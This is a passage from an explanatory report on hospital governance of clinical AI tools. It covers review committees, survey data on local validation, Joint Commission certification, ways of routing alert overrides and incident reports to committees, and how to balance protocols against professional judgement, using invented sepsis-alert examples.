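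The clearest published case of a committee ending a hospital's use of a tool was about patient data rather than accuracy. CommonSpirit Health, a US system of 150 hospitals, was renegotiating the contract for its AI scribe when the vendor couldn't meet its requirements on the use of that data. Daniel Barchi, the system's chief information officer, recalled telling the vendor, "You know what? You're out." A 25-member committee made the decision, with members from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and the organisation's religious mission. Contract renewal is a good time for such a decision because the hospital can still bargain and has a natural date on which to stop.

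CommonSpirit's committee has also rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, and its dashboard tracks 260 active tools. AHA's account doesn't give the total number of proposals, so we can't tell what share the committee rejected. The account also doesn't mention any tool that CommonSpirit withdrew because monitoring showed it had stopped working well.

### Where the power to refuse sits

Health systems divide the work of tool review in very different ways.

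| Health system | Who examines a tool | Who has authority over its adoption |
|---|---|---|
| CommonSpirit | One committee of 25 | The same committee |
| Mass General Brigham | Specialised working groups | A steering committee, which answers to a group of top managers |
| Emory | Each specialty or department | The same specialty or department, unless a trigger sends the decision higher |
| Mount Sinai | A separate laboratory, for higher-risk tools | The governance team, on the laboratory's advice |
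| North Country | One committee | The committee, within the hospital's executive, clinical and board reporting lines |
| Intermountain | A team for each area of work | The same team |
| A Canadian hospital system | Departments, under a committee's oversight | Heads of department |

Mass General Brigham has the most layers of review. Working groups on topics such as health equity and patient experience study models and vendors in detail. They report their findings to a steering committee with senior staff from digital services, operations, safety, compliance and finance. A body called Digital Trust, which includes about two-thirds of the health system's senior managers, sits above that committee. This structure lets specialists study the proposals while people who control budgets make the final decision, but a proposal may have to satisfy several groups in turn.

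Emory Healthcare in Atlanta wants specialties and departments to set up their own AI governance. Its chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, told Becker's Hospital Review that departments and specialties are the experts on what they need. A decision goes higher only when it involves certain triggers, such as an AI system that deals with patients on its own, an AI agent that carries out tasks, a conflict of interest, or staff using AI without permission.

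The sepsis system from the example might not meet any of these triggers. It sends alerts to nurses, takes no action itself, and came in through a proper request. The surgical department could then approve it alone, even if it missed half the cases. Emory may have other triggers that Safdar didn't mention, but a list built around autonomy and misconduct would let through an ordinary prediction tool that is inaccurate. Specialists are better placed to spot some faults, though they may also be the people who most want the tool. Radiologists, for example, would be more likely than a hospital-wide committee to suspect that new X-ray equipment had disrupted a mammography tool, as happened with Mia in Scotland.

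Mount Sinai in New York separates the people who want an AI tool from those who test it. An independent assurance laboratory checks higher-risk tools for performance, bias and possible harm, advises the governance team, and keeps monitoring any tool that goes live. The work is slow because staff may have to map how clinicians will use a tool, design and run the tests, and set up monitoring. Mount Sinai has more than 100 uses of AI in operation. It is now testing whether Signal 1's platform can match the laboratory's checks with less staff time, using four very different technologies.

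The Canadian hospital system gave its committee much less power. *Building Practical AI Governance in Healthcare* (2025) summarises the case study, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. Interviews with staff showed that the organisation already had several AI tools but no single process for governing them. Only some parts of the organisation checked feasibility, and nobody provided ethical oversight of AI in clinical practice. In workshops, staff designed a committee that would keep a central inventory of tools and oversee them according to their risk, while heads of department would still decide whether to adopt them.

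This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible for the result. It also means the committee may have to persuade a department head to act when it sees a serious problem. The summary describes new policies that the committee was still refining as it applied them to real tools, and gives no results for patients or the tools.

The Canadian committee includes patient representatives, which accounts of the other committees don't mention. North Country mixes enthusiasts with people who had little or no experience of AI, because newcomers ask basic questions about what could go wrong on a ward.

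Few of these systems have published how often their committees meet. The University of Arkansas committee meets every three months, with extra meetings when needed, while the groups beneath it meet as often as once a week. Those smaller groups probably do most of the detailed work.

### How many hospitals check their tools?

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of US hospitals, which Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed in *Health Affairs*. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of hospitals were using predictive models. Only 61% of those had tested models for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those that built their own models were more likely to run both tests. Nong warns in a University of Minnesota summary that poorer hospitals buy "off the shelf" products that may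 not suit their patients.

Chang and colleagues compared 2023 with the following year. Their 2023 figures differ a little from those in Nong's study.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that checked all or most of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |
| After go-live | Not asked | 58% |

A hospital may do one check and not another. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) report in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that in 2024, 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks for most or all of their models, and 32.6% did none of the three that consistently.

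In a 2024 survey, 21% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had checked its models for bias, 15% didn't know whether it had checked them for accuracy, and 18% didn't know whether it monitored them. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer. Someone else at the hospital may well be doing the checks, but if the chief information officer doesn't know, a ward nurse has little chance of finding out whether an alert is reliable.

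Two-thirds of these hospitals (66%) had a committee or task force for predictive AI. Many also gave responsibility to others, including department leaders (60%), a clinical decision support committee (56%) and a senior executive (55%). Most hospitals (74%) gave responsibility to more than one of these, and about a quarter gave it to four.

The hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited didn't reply. The survey also can't distinguish a thorough silent test from a quick read of a vendor's slides. Local checking could therefore be much worse than the percentages suggest.

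The newest results, for 2025, cover only adoption. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, and 77% used generative AI, which produces text or other content. In 2024, 31.5% reported using generative AI, but that year's question covered only AI built into the hospital's electronic records. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, so use almost doubled in a year. No comparable figures show whether review kept up. The older questions about review concerned predictive models, so they reveal little about how hospitals check scribes and summarisers, which are now among the most common tools.

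Hospitals that want to improve their reviews have plenty of frameworks to choose from but little evidence about which ones work. Only six of the 19 that Alami and colleagues reviewed came from primary research. Seventeen scored 3 or less on a scale of 1 to 7 for how well they dealt with implementation, and 14 scored 3 or less for the methods behind them. The two Duke frameworks scored 2 and 3 for practical use. Seven frameworks were rated "high quality" overall, but the researchers set the boundaries so that roughly a third would fall into each class, and a framework needed only a little over 51% to count as high.

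### A certificate for hospitals that review AI

The Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits hospitals in the United States, formed a partnership in June 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. On 17 September 2025 they published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance isn't binding, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a law firm's summary by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues. It covers governance, privacy, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* adds that the guidance recommends local validation and monitoring, steps that many hospitals in the survey left out for at least some of their tools.

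The trade magazine 24x7 reported at the time that workshops with hospitals would lead to more detailed playbooks and then a voluntary certification. Both have since appeared. CHAI (2026) consulted more than 100 healthcare organisations and released the playbooks on 27 May. They set out basic controls in eight areas, including risk assessment, data management and dealings with outside suppliers.

The Joint Commission (2026) opened its voluntary AI certification on 1 June. Any healthcare organisation can apply, even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certificate applies to the organisation and is not an endorsement of any AI product.

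The Joint Commission considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee but dropped the idea. Its chief digital officer, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive that in a very small hospital, the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler and take blood. A clinic buying one ultrasound machine with built-in AI can't find seven specialists to assess it. An organisation therefore has to show that it has a suitable structure, keeps a register of its AI products, and monitors them, but it can decide who does the work.

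Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced on 29 July that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certificate. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the inspection in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor chose a tool from the health system's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the contract, the data behind the evaluation, and the risk grading. The assessor then asked staff whether and how they used it. An emergency nurse said she treated the AI's output as one more piece of data, like a white blood cell count.

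This way of inspecting makes it hard for a hospital to pass with a policy that nobody follows. If the committee approved the sepsis system on the condition that an experienced nurse receives the alerts, the assessor can go to the ward and ask who gets them. But a hospital could have excellent records for a tool that does little for patients. The certificate is also voluntary, so the first hospitals to apply will probably be those that already had a well-developed process.

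### Delay and divided responsibility

Safdar's main objection to a single committee is that it can become "a choke point in the system". For example, if a hospital added 12 AI features a month, as Inova does, and its committee met only every three months, the committee would have 36 new features to consider at each meeting. A two-hour meeting would allow just over three minutes for each, with no time to review older tools. Joseph Sanford, the chief clinical informatics officer at the University of Arkansas, complains that an AI policy is out of date as soon as a committee has passed it.

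Slow reviews can harm patients by delaying a useful tool. To reduce delays, committees reserve full review for riskier tools, as North Country does with its fast track, or hand decisions to people closer to the work, as Emory does. Intermountain added responsibility for AI to the charter of each existing board committee instead of creating a separate AI committee. Its teams for different areas of work aim to approve or reject an idea within 30 days. But Intermountain hasn't said how often they meet that target, and a silent test of the sepsis system would take far longer if only a few surgical patients develop sepsis each month.

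The survey by Everson and colleagues provides weak evidence that hospitals that review AI more carefully adopt it more slowly. Among hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to start within a year. Among those that did only one check, 61% already used it and 18% planned to. The more careful hospitals may have waited because they were reviewing tools thoroughly. They may also have had other reasons, since for-profit hospitals in particular tended to be planning to adopt generative AI rather than already using it. In either case, hospitals lose out by waiting a year only if the tool turns out to be good.

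The second objection is that a committee can discuss a tool at length without being responsible for what happens next. When four people or groups share accountability, as in about a quarter of the surveyed hospitals, each may assume that another is monitoring the tool. Tian (2026), in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, argues that many clinical AI projects fade away after a trial because no lasting part of the hospital is responsible for them. The argument draws on 18 months at a large teaching hospital in Hebei, China, which set up a medical AI laboratory by formal order and made it responsible for the hospital's AI platform. The platform's uses included supporting tumour board decisions.

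The Hebei hospital once suspended an AI service until it had settled who had the authority to update it. Committees can easily overlook that question when they approve a tool, but an update can change how the tool behaves for every patient. Tian concludes that hospitals work out much of their governance only when they run into such problems. The evidence comes from one hospital's own documents, which show that staff kept using the services but not whether patients did better. The hospital also had far more money and technical staff than a place like North Country.

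The simplest way to address divided responsibility is to name an owner for the tool, which even a very small hospital can do. But the owner, who must tell the committee if the tool isn't working, is often the person who asked for it and persuaded colleagues to use it. The head nurse who championed the sepsis system might sincerely blame a poor result on a bad month. Mount Sinai's laboratory avoids this problem by having someone else measure the results. A hospital without a laboratory could at least ask someone from another department to collect the figures before the owner explains them.

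## How do problems seen in single cases reach a committee?

A committee that reviews a tool once a year depends on other people to tell it what goes wrong between reviews. Suppose the nurse who looked after the 58-year-old woman has answered five sepsis alerts in a week. All five patients had just come back from the operating theatre, and none had an infection. She and the doctors made a sound decision about each patient, but the pattern across all five is a matter for tool review, and the committee doesn't know about it.

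It could find out in at least five ways:

| Route | What it catches | What it misses | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override comments, which staff type when they dismiss an alert | Alerts that fire wrongly and annoy people | Alerts that should have fired but didn't | The team that maintains the alerts |
| Incident reports | Harm or near misses that someone connects with the tool | Faults that nobody notices or links to AI | The patient safety team, which has to tell the tool's owner |
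| Morbidity and mortality conferences | Serious harm, examined in depth | Near misses and frequent small errors | The department that holds the conference |
| Audits of a sample of cases | Bad advice that nobody complained about | Rare faults | The clinical quality team |
| Ward visits by informatics staff | Habits and workarounds that nobody writes down | Problems on shifts without a visit | The visitors, who have to take the problem to the committee |

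### What staff type when they dismiss an alert

The best-documented route is the override comment, although most of the research is on rule-based alerts. These fire when a patient's record meets preset conditions, such as potassium below 3.0.

At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reviewing alert overrides noticed that some of the comments sounded angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then tested whether such comments could reveal faulty alerts. Over almost two years, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them drew ten or more comments each, 36,369 in all. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules and compared them with the rule's logic and the patients' records.

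Sixty-two rules were counted as broken because they had fired when their own logic should have prevented it. Another 13 didn't account for important information in the patient's chart. Together, the two groups made up more than a quarter of all the rules in use. A single misfire was enough for a rule to be counted as broken, so the total doesn't show how often these rules went wrong.

Some of the faults were simple. One alert warned doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium result, but it also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged blood sample) instead of a number. After the hospital corrected the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another alert, to which one user had replied "you are stupid", told doctors to prescribe a beta blocker for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug list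 put carvedilol in a different class.

How often an alert drew a comment was a poor guide to whether its rule was faulty. Only 8 of the 20 rules ranked highest on this measure had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so the researchers would expect from picking at random. Ranking rules by the share of comments that showed irritation in their words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, and a trained text classifier put 17 there. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so Partners decided that staff could read them all. The team that maintains the alerts now gets a daily email of the previous day's comments, with those that show irritation highlighted.

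Other hospitals may have much less to read. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC", leaving about one usable comment per 1,000 overrides.

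Doctors who override an alert aren't always objecting to it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 742 overrides of an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. In 650 of them, doctors said they would repeat the measurement, check the chart or talk to the patient. A committee that looked only at the override rate could mistake this sensible caution for rejection of the alert.

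Comments also can't reveal an alert that never appeared. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that alerts that failed to fire were particularly hard to detect and that faults often lasted a long time. For the sepsis system, a missing alert is the more dangerous kind of error.

A reviewer can show that a rule-based alert is broken by finding one case where it fired though its conditions weren't met, but an AI risk score has no written conditions to check. If the committee expects only 14% of flagged surgical patients to have sepsis, it learns nothing new from one comment about a false alert. Twenty such comments about patients who have just left the operating theatre are more useful because the system may be doing worse than expected for that group.

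### Clinicians who repaired the alerts themselves

Adam Wright, who designed the Boston study, later helped run the Clickbusters programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Vanderbilt's 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted them 1.5% of the time. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes how 24 volunteers reviewed some of these alerts in two rounds during 2020.

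Each volunteer chose an alert and worked through ten steps. They checked its logic, history and firing data, read override comments, and could email the people who received it most often. They also reviewed the clinical evidence and discussed possible changes with the departments affected. After that, the alert was rebuilt, tested and released, and the result was measured. VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) adds that the programme's sponsors either ruled on each recommended change or sent it to a clinical governance committee.

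The volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. Vanderbilt turned off 10, changed 42 and left 32 as they were. These changes cut weekly firings by 71,227, about 15%. More than half of the reduction (40,813) came from turning off a single unnecessary alert about chronic care. The volunteer who reviewed it was a primary care doctor without the hospital's certificate in building alerts. Vanderbilt had only 42,982 interruptive firings a week before the programme began, although VUMC News describes all 71,227 of the eliminated firings as "interruptive".

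Alerts that fire less often should save staff time, but McCoy and colleagues didn't measure whether patients did better. The programme also gave a prize for the most clicks removed, which could tempt someone to switch off a useful alert. Having sponsors or a committee approve each change gives some protection against that.

Clickbusters took its leaders about 120 hours to set up, and volunteers spent from 2 to more than 20 hours each. Vanderbilt could draw on 70 clinicians and other staff trained in customising its records system. A small hospital would have to rely more on its IT department, and even Vanderbilt's volunteers might be able to fix less in an AI tool. Hospital staff can usually change who receives an alert and when, and sometimes the threshold, but the vendor has to fix faults inside a commercial model.

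Even an expert panel with good data may not know why an alert is failing. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Mayo Clinic team screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts and found that 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of these, which warned that a patient was not under the right infection precautions, had become much more frequent in April 2023. The panel of more than 30 experts didn't recognise it, and technical staff found no error in its logic.

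A dashboard could show when the overrides rose, but the reasons came from interviews with people from the site where most of them occurred. Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. The alert was also going to bedside nurses, many of them new, who did not think monitoring infection precautions was their job. The team recommended sending it silently to infection control staff instead.

Some complaints will reach a committee that can't do much about them. Mayo's panel attributed four of the eight alerts with the most overrides to regulatory requirements. The committee can still tell the ward why such an alert has to stay, which may save staff from reporting it again.

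### Incident reports and conferences

Staff can report a fault directly instead of leaving a comment that may go unread. In an earlier collection of 68 alert malfunctions at US institutions, which Aaron and colleagues cite, the most common way of finding a fault was a user's report to the help desk, the safety reporting system or the people who maintained the alerts. Override comments revealed five. The collection included only faults that somebody had found, so it doesn't show how many were missed by both routes.

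AI errors may be harder to report because people have to know that AI was involved. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) warns that existing patient safety monitoring is poorly suited to detecting AI risks. Hospitals have traditionally relied on clinicians, patients and families to notice safety events, but a patient who would notice a wrong tablet can't tell that a risk score should have been higher.

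Suppose the woman does develop sepsis, but the system never flags her and antibiotics start six hours late. A nurse reports the delay. Unless the form asks whether an AI tool was in use, the safety team may blame the delay on a busy night, and the tool's owner will never see the report. Adding that question takes little effort, but someone still has to look up the patient's score and pass the case on.

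In 2026, US health systems were still working out how to bring problems seen in single cases to a committee. In May, a panel organised by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) listed four practical questions to examine, including the reporting of AI errors through existing incident systems. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* covers a discussion led by Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's AI evaluation and governance programme. One speaker pointed to "the lack of any real safeguards" and urged organisations to rethink their safety processes.

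Clinicians also discuss AI faults online. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed 2,267 passages from clinicians' discussions of AI scribes on Reddit. Contributors described notes that left things out, invented details or attributed words to the wrong speaker. Nobody verified these accounts, and the researchers had searched specifically for words such as "error" and "hallucination", so the passages can't show how common the faults are. They also don't show whether the contributors had told their own hospitals.

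When a patient suffers serious harm, a morbidity and mortality conference can examine the case in much more detail than a report form allows. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) describes one programme's eight-person review board, which selects cases, looks for errors in the system of care and helps practices make the recommended changes. Many conferences achieve less, and StayCurrentMD's *Reframing the Surgical Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (2025) says that surgical conferences traditionally suffer from biased recall, reluctance and a lack of "effective output".

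These accounts describe ordinary clinical errors, so we can only infer how well a conference would handle an AI error. The department might discuss why the doctor was slow without asking why the sepsis system gave no warning. The person preparing the case could prevent this by including each AI tool's output, when it appeared and who saw it. The department also has to send its conclusion about the tool to the AI governance committee, which may need a version without the confidential discussion of individual staff.

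### Auditing cases that nobody complained about

The other way to find errors is to have experts check randomly chosen cases. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, did this at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. A hospital could audit a chatbot or treatment adviser in much the same way.

The clinics' staff, mostly clinical officers rather than doctors, could press a button in the patient's record to get advice from GPT-4o. They used the tool in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024. The researchers took a random sample with the same mix of ages as the clinics' patients and ended up with 1,469 encounters.

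Thirty Kenyan doctors trained for half a day as reviewers, and each then scored 30 practice records. Four other physicians had already scored and discussed these records to agree on reference answers. All 30 reviewers came close enough to those answers to continue. Most records in the main sample had one reviewer, but a second reviewer scored a random 10% without seeing the first one's scores. Only the four physicians who set the reference answers were a forum, because the reviewers weren't allowed to discuss cases.

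The reviewers judged that 99% of the AI's responses mostly or fully agreed with local guidelines, and that 3.4% contained invented or inaccurate information. In one response, the AI expanded "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, to "female genital circumcision". In others, it treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A clinician who saw one such mistake might ignore it, but someone who sees several in an audit can ask the developer to add local abbreviations and normal ranges.

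The audit also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), but the clinics' quality team found no patient harmed as a result. An incident system that records only injuries would therefore have produced no cases to review.

In 67 of the 115, the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians reduced or removed a risk in their original plan with the AI's help in 118 encounters, but kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice in 362 others. These counts suggest that clinicians followed bad advice more readily than good advice, but they may overstate the difference. When the researchers rechecked the cases that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns, the AI had often just failed to correct a mistake already in the clinician's notes. If that was also true of many minor concerns, then in some of the 67 cases the clinician was keeping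 their own plan rather than following the AI.

The reviewers' judgements also varied. One reviewer reported 10 of the 37 major concerns, although nobody reviewed more than about 8% of the sample. Agweyu and colleagues measured agreement on the cases that two people reviewed, but published the figures only in a supplement. A hospital where most cases have only one reviewer should have a second person check every serious finding before the committee acts on it.

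Few hospitals could review 1,469 cases for each tool, and smaller audits miss more faults. If a fault affects 2% of outputs, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. With 150 cases, the chance falls to about 5%. Once comments or reports suggest which patients a fault affects, the hospital can audit that group instead of sampling everyone.

### Sending someone to the ward

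Staff who have given up on a tool may not type a comment or file a report. At South Shore Health in Massachusetts, nurses who specialise in information systems regularly visit inpatient units and outpatient clinics to find out where technology is helping or hindering care. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Why some CIOs are reining in AI* describes them as a bridge between clinicians and the IT department. South Shore's chief information officer, Sam Ash, also works in the intensive care unit each week.

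A usage report would have shown only that staff in the heart surgery unit rarely used their sepsis tool, but a visitor could have asked them why.

South Shore has an executive council that sets priorities, with groups beneath it for areas such as clinical software. This gives the visiting nurses somewhere to take a problem. Becker's account doesn't include the number of problems they have found or the number the hospital has fixed. Timing also limits what the nurses see, because a nurse who visits on weekday mornings won't see how the night shift handles alerts.

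### One false alert, from complaint to reply

The following example is entirely invented. It is about the sepsis alerts that fired for patients just out of surgery.

| Day | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ward nurse | Dismisses an alert and types "just back from theatre, pulse always up" |
| 2 | Informatics nurse | Reads the comment in the daily email and finds 11 similar ones from three wards |
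| 5 | Informatics nurse | Visits the wards and learns that some staff now dismiss these alerts without going to the bed |
| 6 | The tool's owner | Asks staff to keep checking every flagged patient, and asks data staff to investigate |
| 20 | Data staff | Report how other thresholds would have worked for the last 1,000 surgical patients |
| 27 | AI governance committee | Chooses a new threshold for the first 24 hours after surgery |
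| 34 | IT staff | Test the change, switch it on and record the old setting |
| 35 | The tool's owner | Replies to the three wards |

The system currently alerts staff when a patient's score reaches 40 out of 100. Of the last 1,000 patients, 20 had sepsis. More than half of the false alerts came in the first 24 hours after surgery, so the data staff compare four settings:

| Setting | False alerts | Patients with sepsis flagged | PPV |
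|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at all times | 98 | 16 of 20 | 14% |
| 55 at all times | 34 | 12 of 20 | 26% |
| No alerts for 24 hours after surgery, then 40 | 46 | 13 of 20 | 22% |
| 55 for 24 hours after surgery, then 40 | 60 | 16 of 20, one of them three hours later | 21% |

A threshold of 55 at all times has the best PPV and the fewest false alerts, but it misses four more patients with sepsis than the current setting. The committee chooses 55 for the first 24 hours and 40 after that. This removes 38 false alerts and still flags all 16 patients, though it flags one of them three hours later.

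Only three of the 16 had their alert in the first 24 hours, which is too few to show that the higher threshold is safe. The committee therefore approves it for three months. During that time, data staff will look up every surgical patient who develops sepsis within two days of an operation and check whether the old threshold would have given an earlier warning. They have to search records because nobody can comment on an alert that didn't appear.

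In the reply, the owner thanks the nurse who wrote the first comment and tells the wards what changed and when. The owner also explains that the committee kept the early alerts because three of the patients flagged had sepsis, and asks staff to report any patient whose alert seems to have come too late.

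## How much should protocol decide, and how much professional judgement?

Even with a better threshold, the sepsis system can't determine what the nurse and doctor should do for a particular patient. The hospital could write a protocol, a fixed set of instructions, that requires blood tests and antibiotics for every flagged patient. It could also leave the response entirely to the staff on duty, or require some steps and leave the others to their judgement.

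### What a protocol offers

Under a protocol, the 58-year-old woman gets the same checks at three o'clock on a Sunday morning as on a Tuesday afternoon. The hospital can also measure whether staff followed the protocol much more easily than whether doctors used good judgement. If a doctor must see every flagged patient within 30 minutes, data staff can count how often that happened.

A shared measure can help when specialists have different priorities. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, reports on focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. One developer described an AI tool that rates frailty so that surgeons and anaesthetists consider a patient's overall health before an operation.

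Protocols can also protect junior staff. Senior doctors assess their juniors' progress, and *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) describes how rank can discourage juniors from sharing opinions or even facts. If a protocol requires a nurse to phone a senior doctor, the call no longer looks like a personal challenge. The Sepsis Watch nurses had to pick a good moment to call, and might have needed less tact under such a rule.

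But a badly chosen threshold affects every patient in the same way. A high compliance figure may also show only that staff know which boxes to tick. One Houston doctor said of sepsis alerts, "you've figured out what you need to click to get past it."

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued for rules on grounds of accuracy. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as who would do well in training or break parole. In all but one, the rule roughly matched or beat the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 studies and found rules about 10% more accurate on average. Rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6% to 16%. One likely reason is that people,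 unlike rules, don't give the same fact the same weight every time.

This supports a rule that researchers have tested on similar patients. A hospital that moves a sepsis system from the emergency department to the surgical wards doesn't have that evidence until it runs a local test. The studies also compared predictions rather than decisions. A score can estimate the woman's risk of sepsis, but whether to give her antibiotics also depends on the harm from treating her needlessly or too late. Another Houston doctor said a hospital has to set the threshold, plan the action that follows, and ask "how much are we willing to be wrong".

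### The broken leg, and why people see too many of them

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a rule. Suppose a statistical rule gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should drop the prediction, however good the rule is, because it doesn't account for the injury.

Clinicians often know things that an AI system doesn't, such as that a patient has just walked back from the bathroom. But a broken leg that prevents an outing predicted by a rule is an unusually clear case. Anyone can verify the break, it makes the outing almost impossible, and the rule didn't account for it. Few facts on a ward meet all three conditions. The patient's walk could explain her fast pulse, but not why her wound looks redder.

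In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who can overrule statistical predictions tend to find too many exceptions, so they overturn more correct predictions than incorrect ones. They thought experts might do better than the statistical predictions alone if they overruled them less often, but said nobody had studied this adequately.

Overriding an AI tool's yes-or-no answers increases the number of right answers only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose the tool is right for 85 of 100 patients, and a team overrides it for 10. If the tool was wrong about four of the 10, the team corrects four answers but changes six right ones to wrong, leaving 83 right. If the team overrides only three answers, all of them wrong, 88 are right.

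The endoscopists in the Barrett's oesophagus study fell well short of that. When their final diagnosis differed from the AI's, the AI was wrong only a quarter of the time. The London screening pairs did much better, since about 96% of the AI recalls they overruled were for women without cancer. But this method counts all mistakes equally, and a missed cancer can do far more harm than an unnecessary recall.

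Patients' preferences are a separate argument for judgement, because a protocol can require staff to ask patients what they want but can't specify the answer in advance. A patient can reasonably refuse a treatment even when the AI's prediction is right. For example, a tumour board might recommend removing only the tumour and then giving radiotherapy, but a woman who lives three hours from the nearest radiotherapy machine might prefer to have the whole breast removed. *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation* (Yüksel Elgin and Elgin, 2024) reports that 23 Turkish health professionals raised a related concern about keeping care individual when AI helps to allocate resources.

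### Four rules for disagreements

A hospital can choose among several rules for what happens when staff and an AI system disagree.

| Rule | What staff must do | Where it fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI unless a reason is recorded | Write down why they are not following it | A well-tested tool and a low-risk action, such as a blood test | Staff type anything to close the box |
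| Treat the AI as advice only | Nothing beyond their usual duties | A tool with little local testing | Staff dismiss a correct alert and leave no trace |
| Get a second opinion on disagreement | Ask a colleague before overriding | A serious decision that can wait a few minutes | Staff accept the AI's advice to avoid the extra call |
| Escalate high-risk cases | Involve a senior colleague, even if they agree with the AI | A decision that is hard to reverse | Senior staff get too many calls |

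The quality of recorded reasons depends on what the hospital asks for on the form. At the two Saudi hospitals mentioned earlier, most typed comments were meaningless. A hospital could ask for a fact that someone else can check, such as "just back from theatre", rather than accept "clinical judgement" as a reason.

Even unplanned second opinions can take considerable staff time. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, interviewed a UK radiologist who had heard of a case in which an AI system reported bleeding and a radiologist said there was none. The treating doctor saw the AI's result and insisted that the radiologist phone a specialist at another centre in the middle of the night to confirm that there was no bleed.

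With its new threshold, the sepsis system in the earlier example flags 76 of every 1,000 surgical patients. If staff wanted to dismiss 50 of those alerts and each required a 10-minute second opinion, colleagues would spend more than eight hours giving them. The rule would also make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing, which could increase automation bias. The hospital could reduce the pressure to agree by having someone check a sample of accepted alerts.

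Escalation works best with triggers that don't come from the AI. Emory uses triggers to decide which tools need higher approval, and a ward can use them to decide which patients a senior doctor should see. If a high AI score is the only trigger, a patient whom the system wrongly scores as low-risk never reaches a senior doctor. Very low blood pressure or a nurse's serious concern should be enough to escalate, whatever the AI score.

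The first three rules don't help when the AI misses a patient and staff miss the same signs, because there is no disagreement. The hospital also needs a rule that staff must never skip a check they would otherwise make because the AI gave no alert.

### One sepsis alert, step by step

This example is invented, and its time limits are not treatment advice. On the second night after an operation, a woman scores 48, above the threshold of 40. The doctor thinks pain explains her fast pulse, but the nurse is worried about the wound.

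| Time | What happens | What the protocol fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | An experienced nurse receives the alert | Who receives it | Nothing |
| 02:20 | The nurse examines the woman | A visit within 15 minutes and a set of measurements | What else to look for |
| 02:25 | The nurse phones the doctor | The nurse gives the score, the findings and a personal view | What that view is |
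| 02:40 | The doctor examines her and suggests waiting | A visit within 30 minutes of the alert | The diagnosis and the plan |
| 02:50 | The nurse disagrees, and they call an intensive care doctor | A second opinion whenever they disagree | The second doctor's advice |
| 03:10 | All three favour antibiotics, and the woman says that one drug once made her very ill | Staff ask about allergies and preferences | Whether to treat her, and with which drug |
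| 03:15 | The doctor records the plan and the redder wound as the deciding fact | A recorded decision with a checkable reason | The wording |
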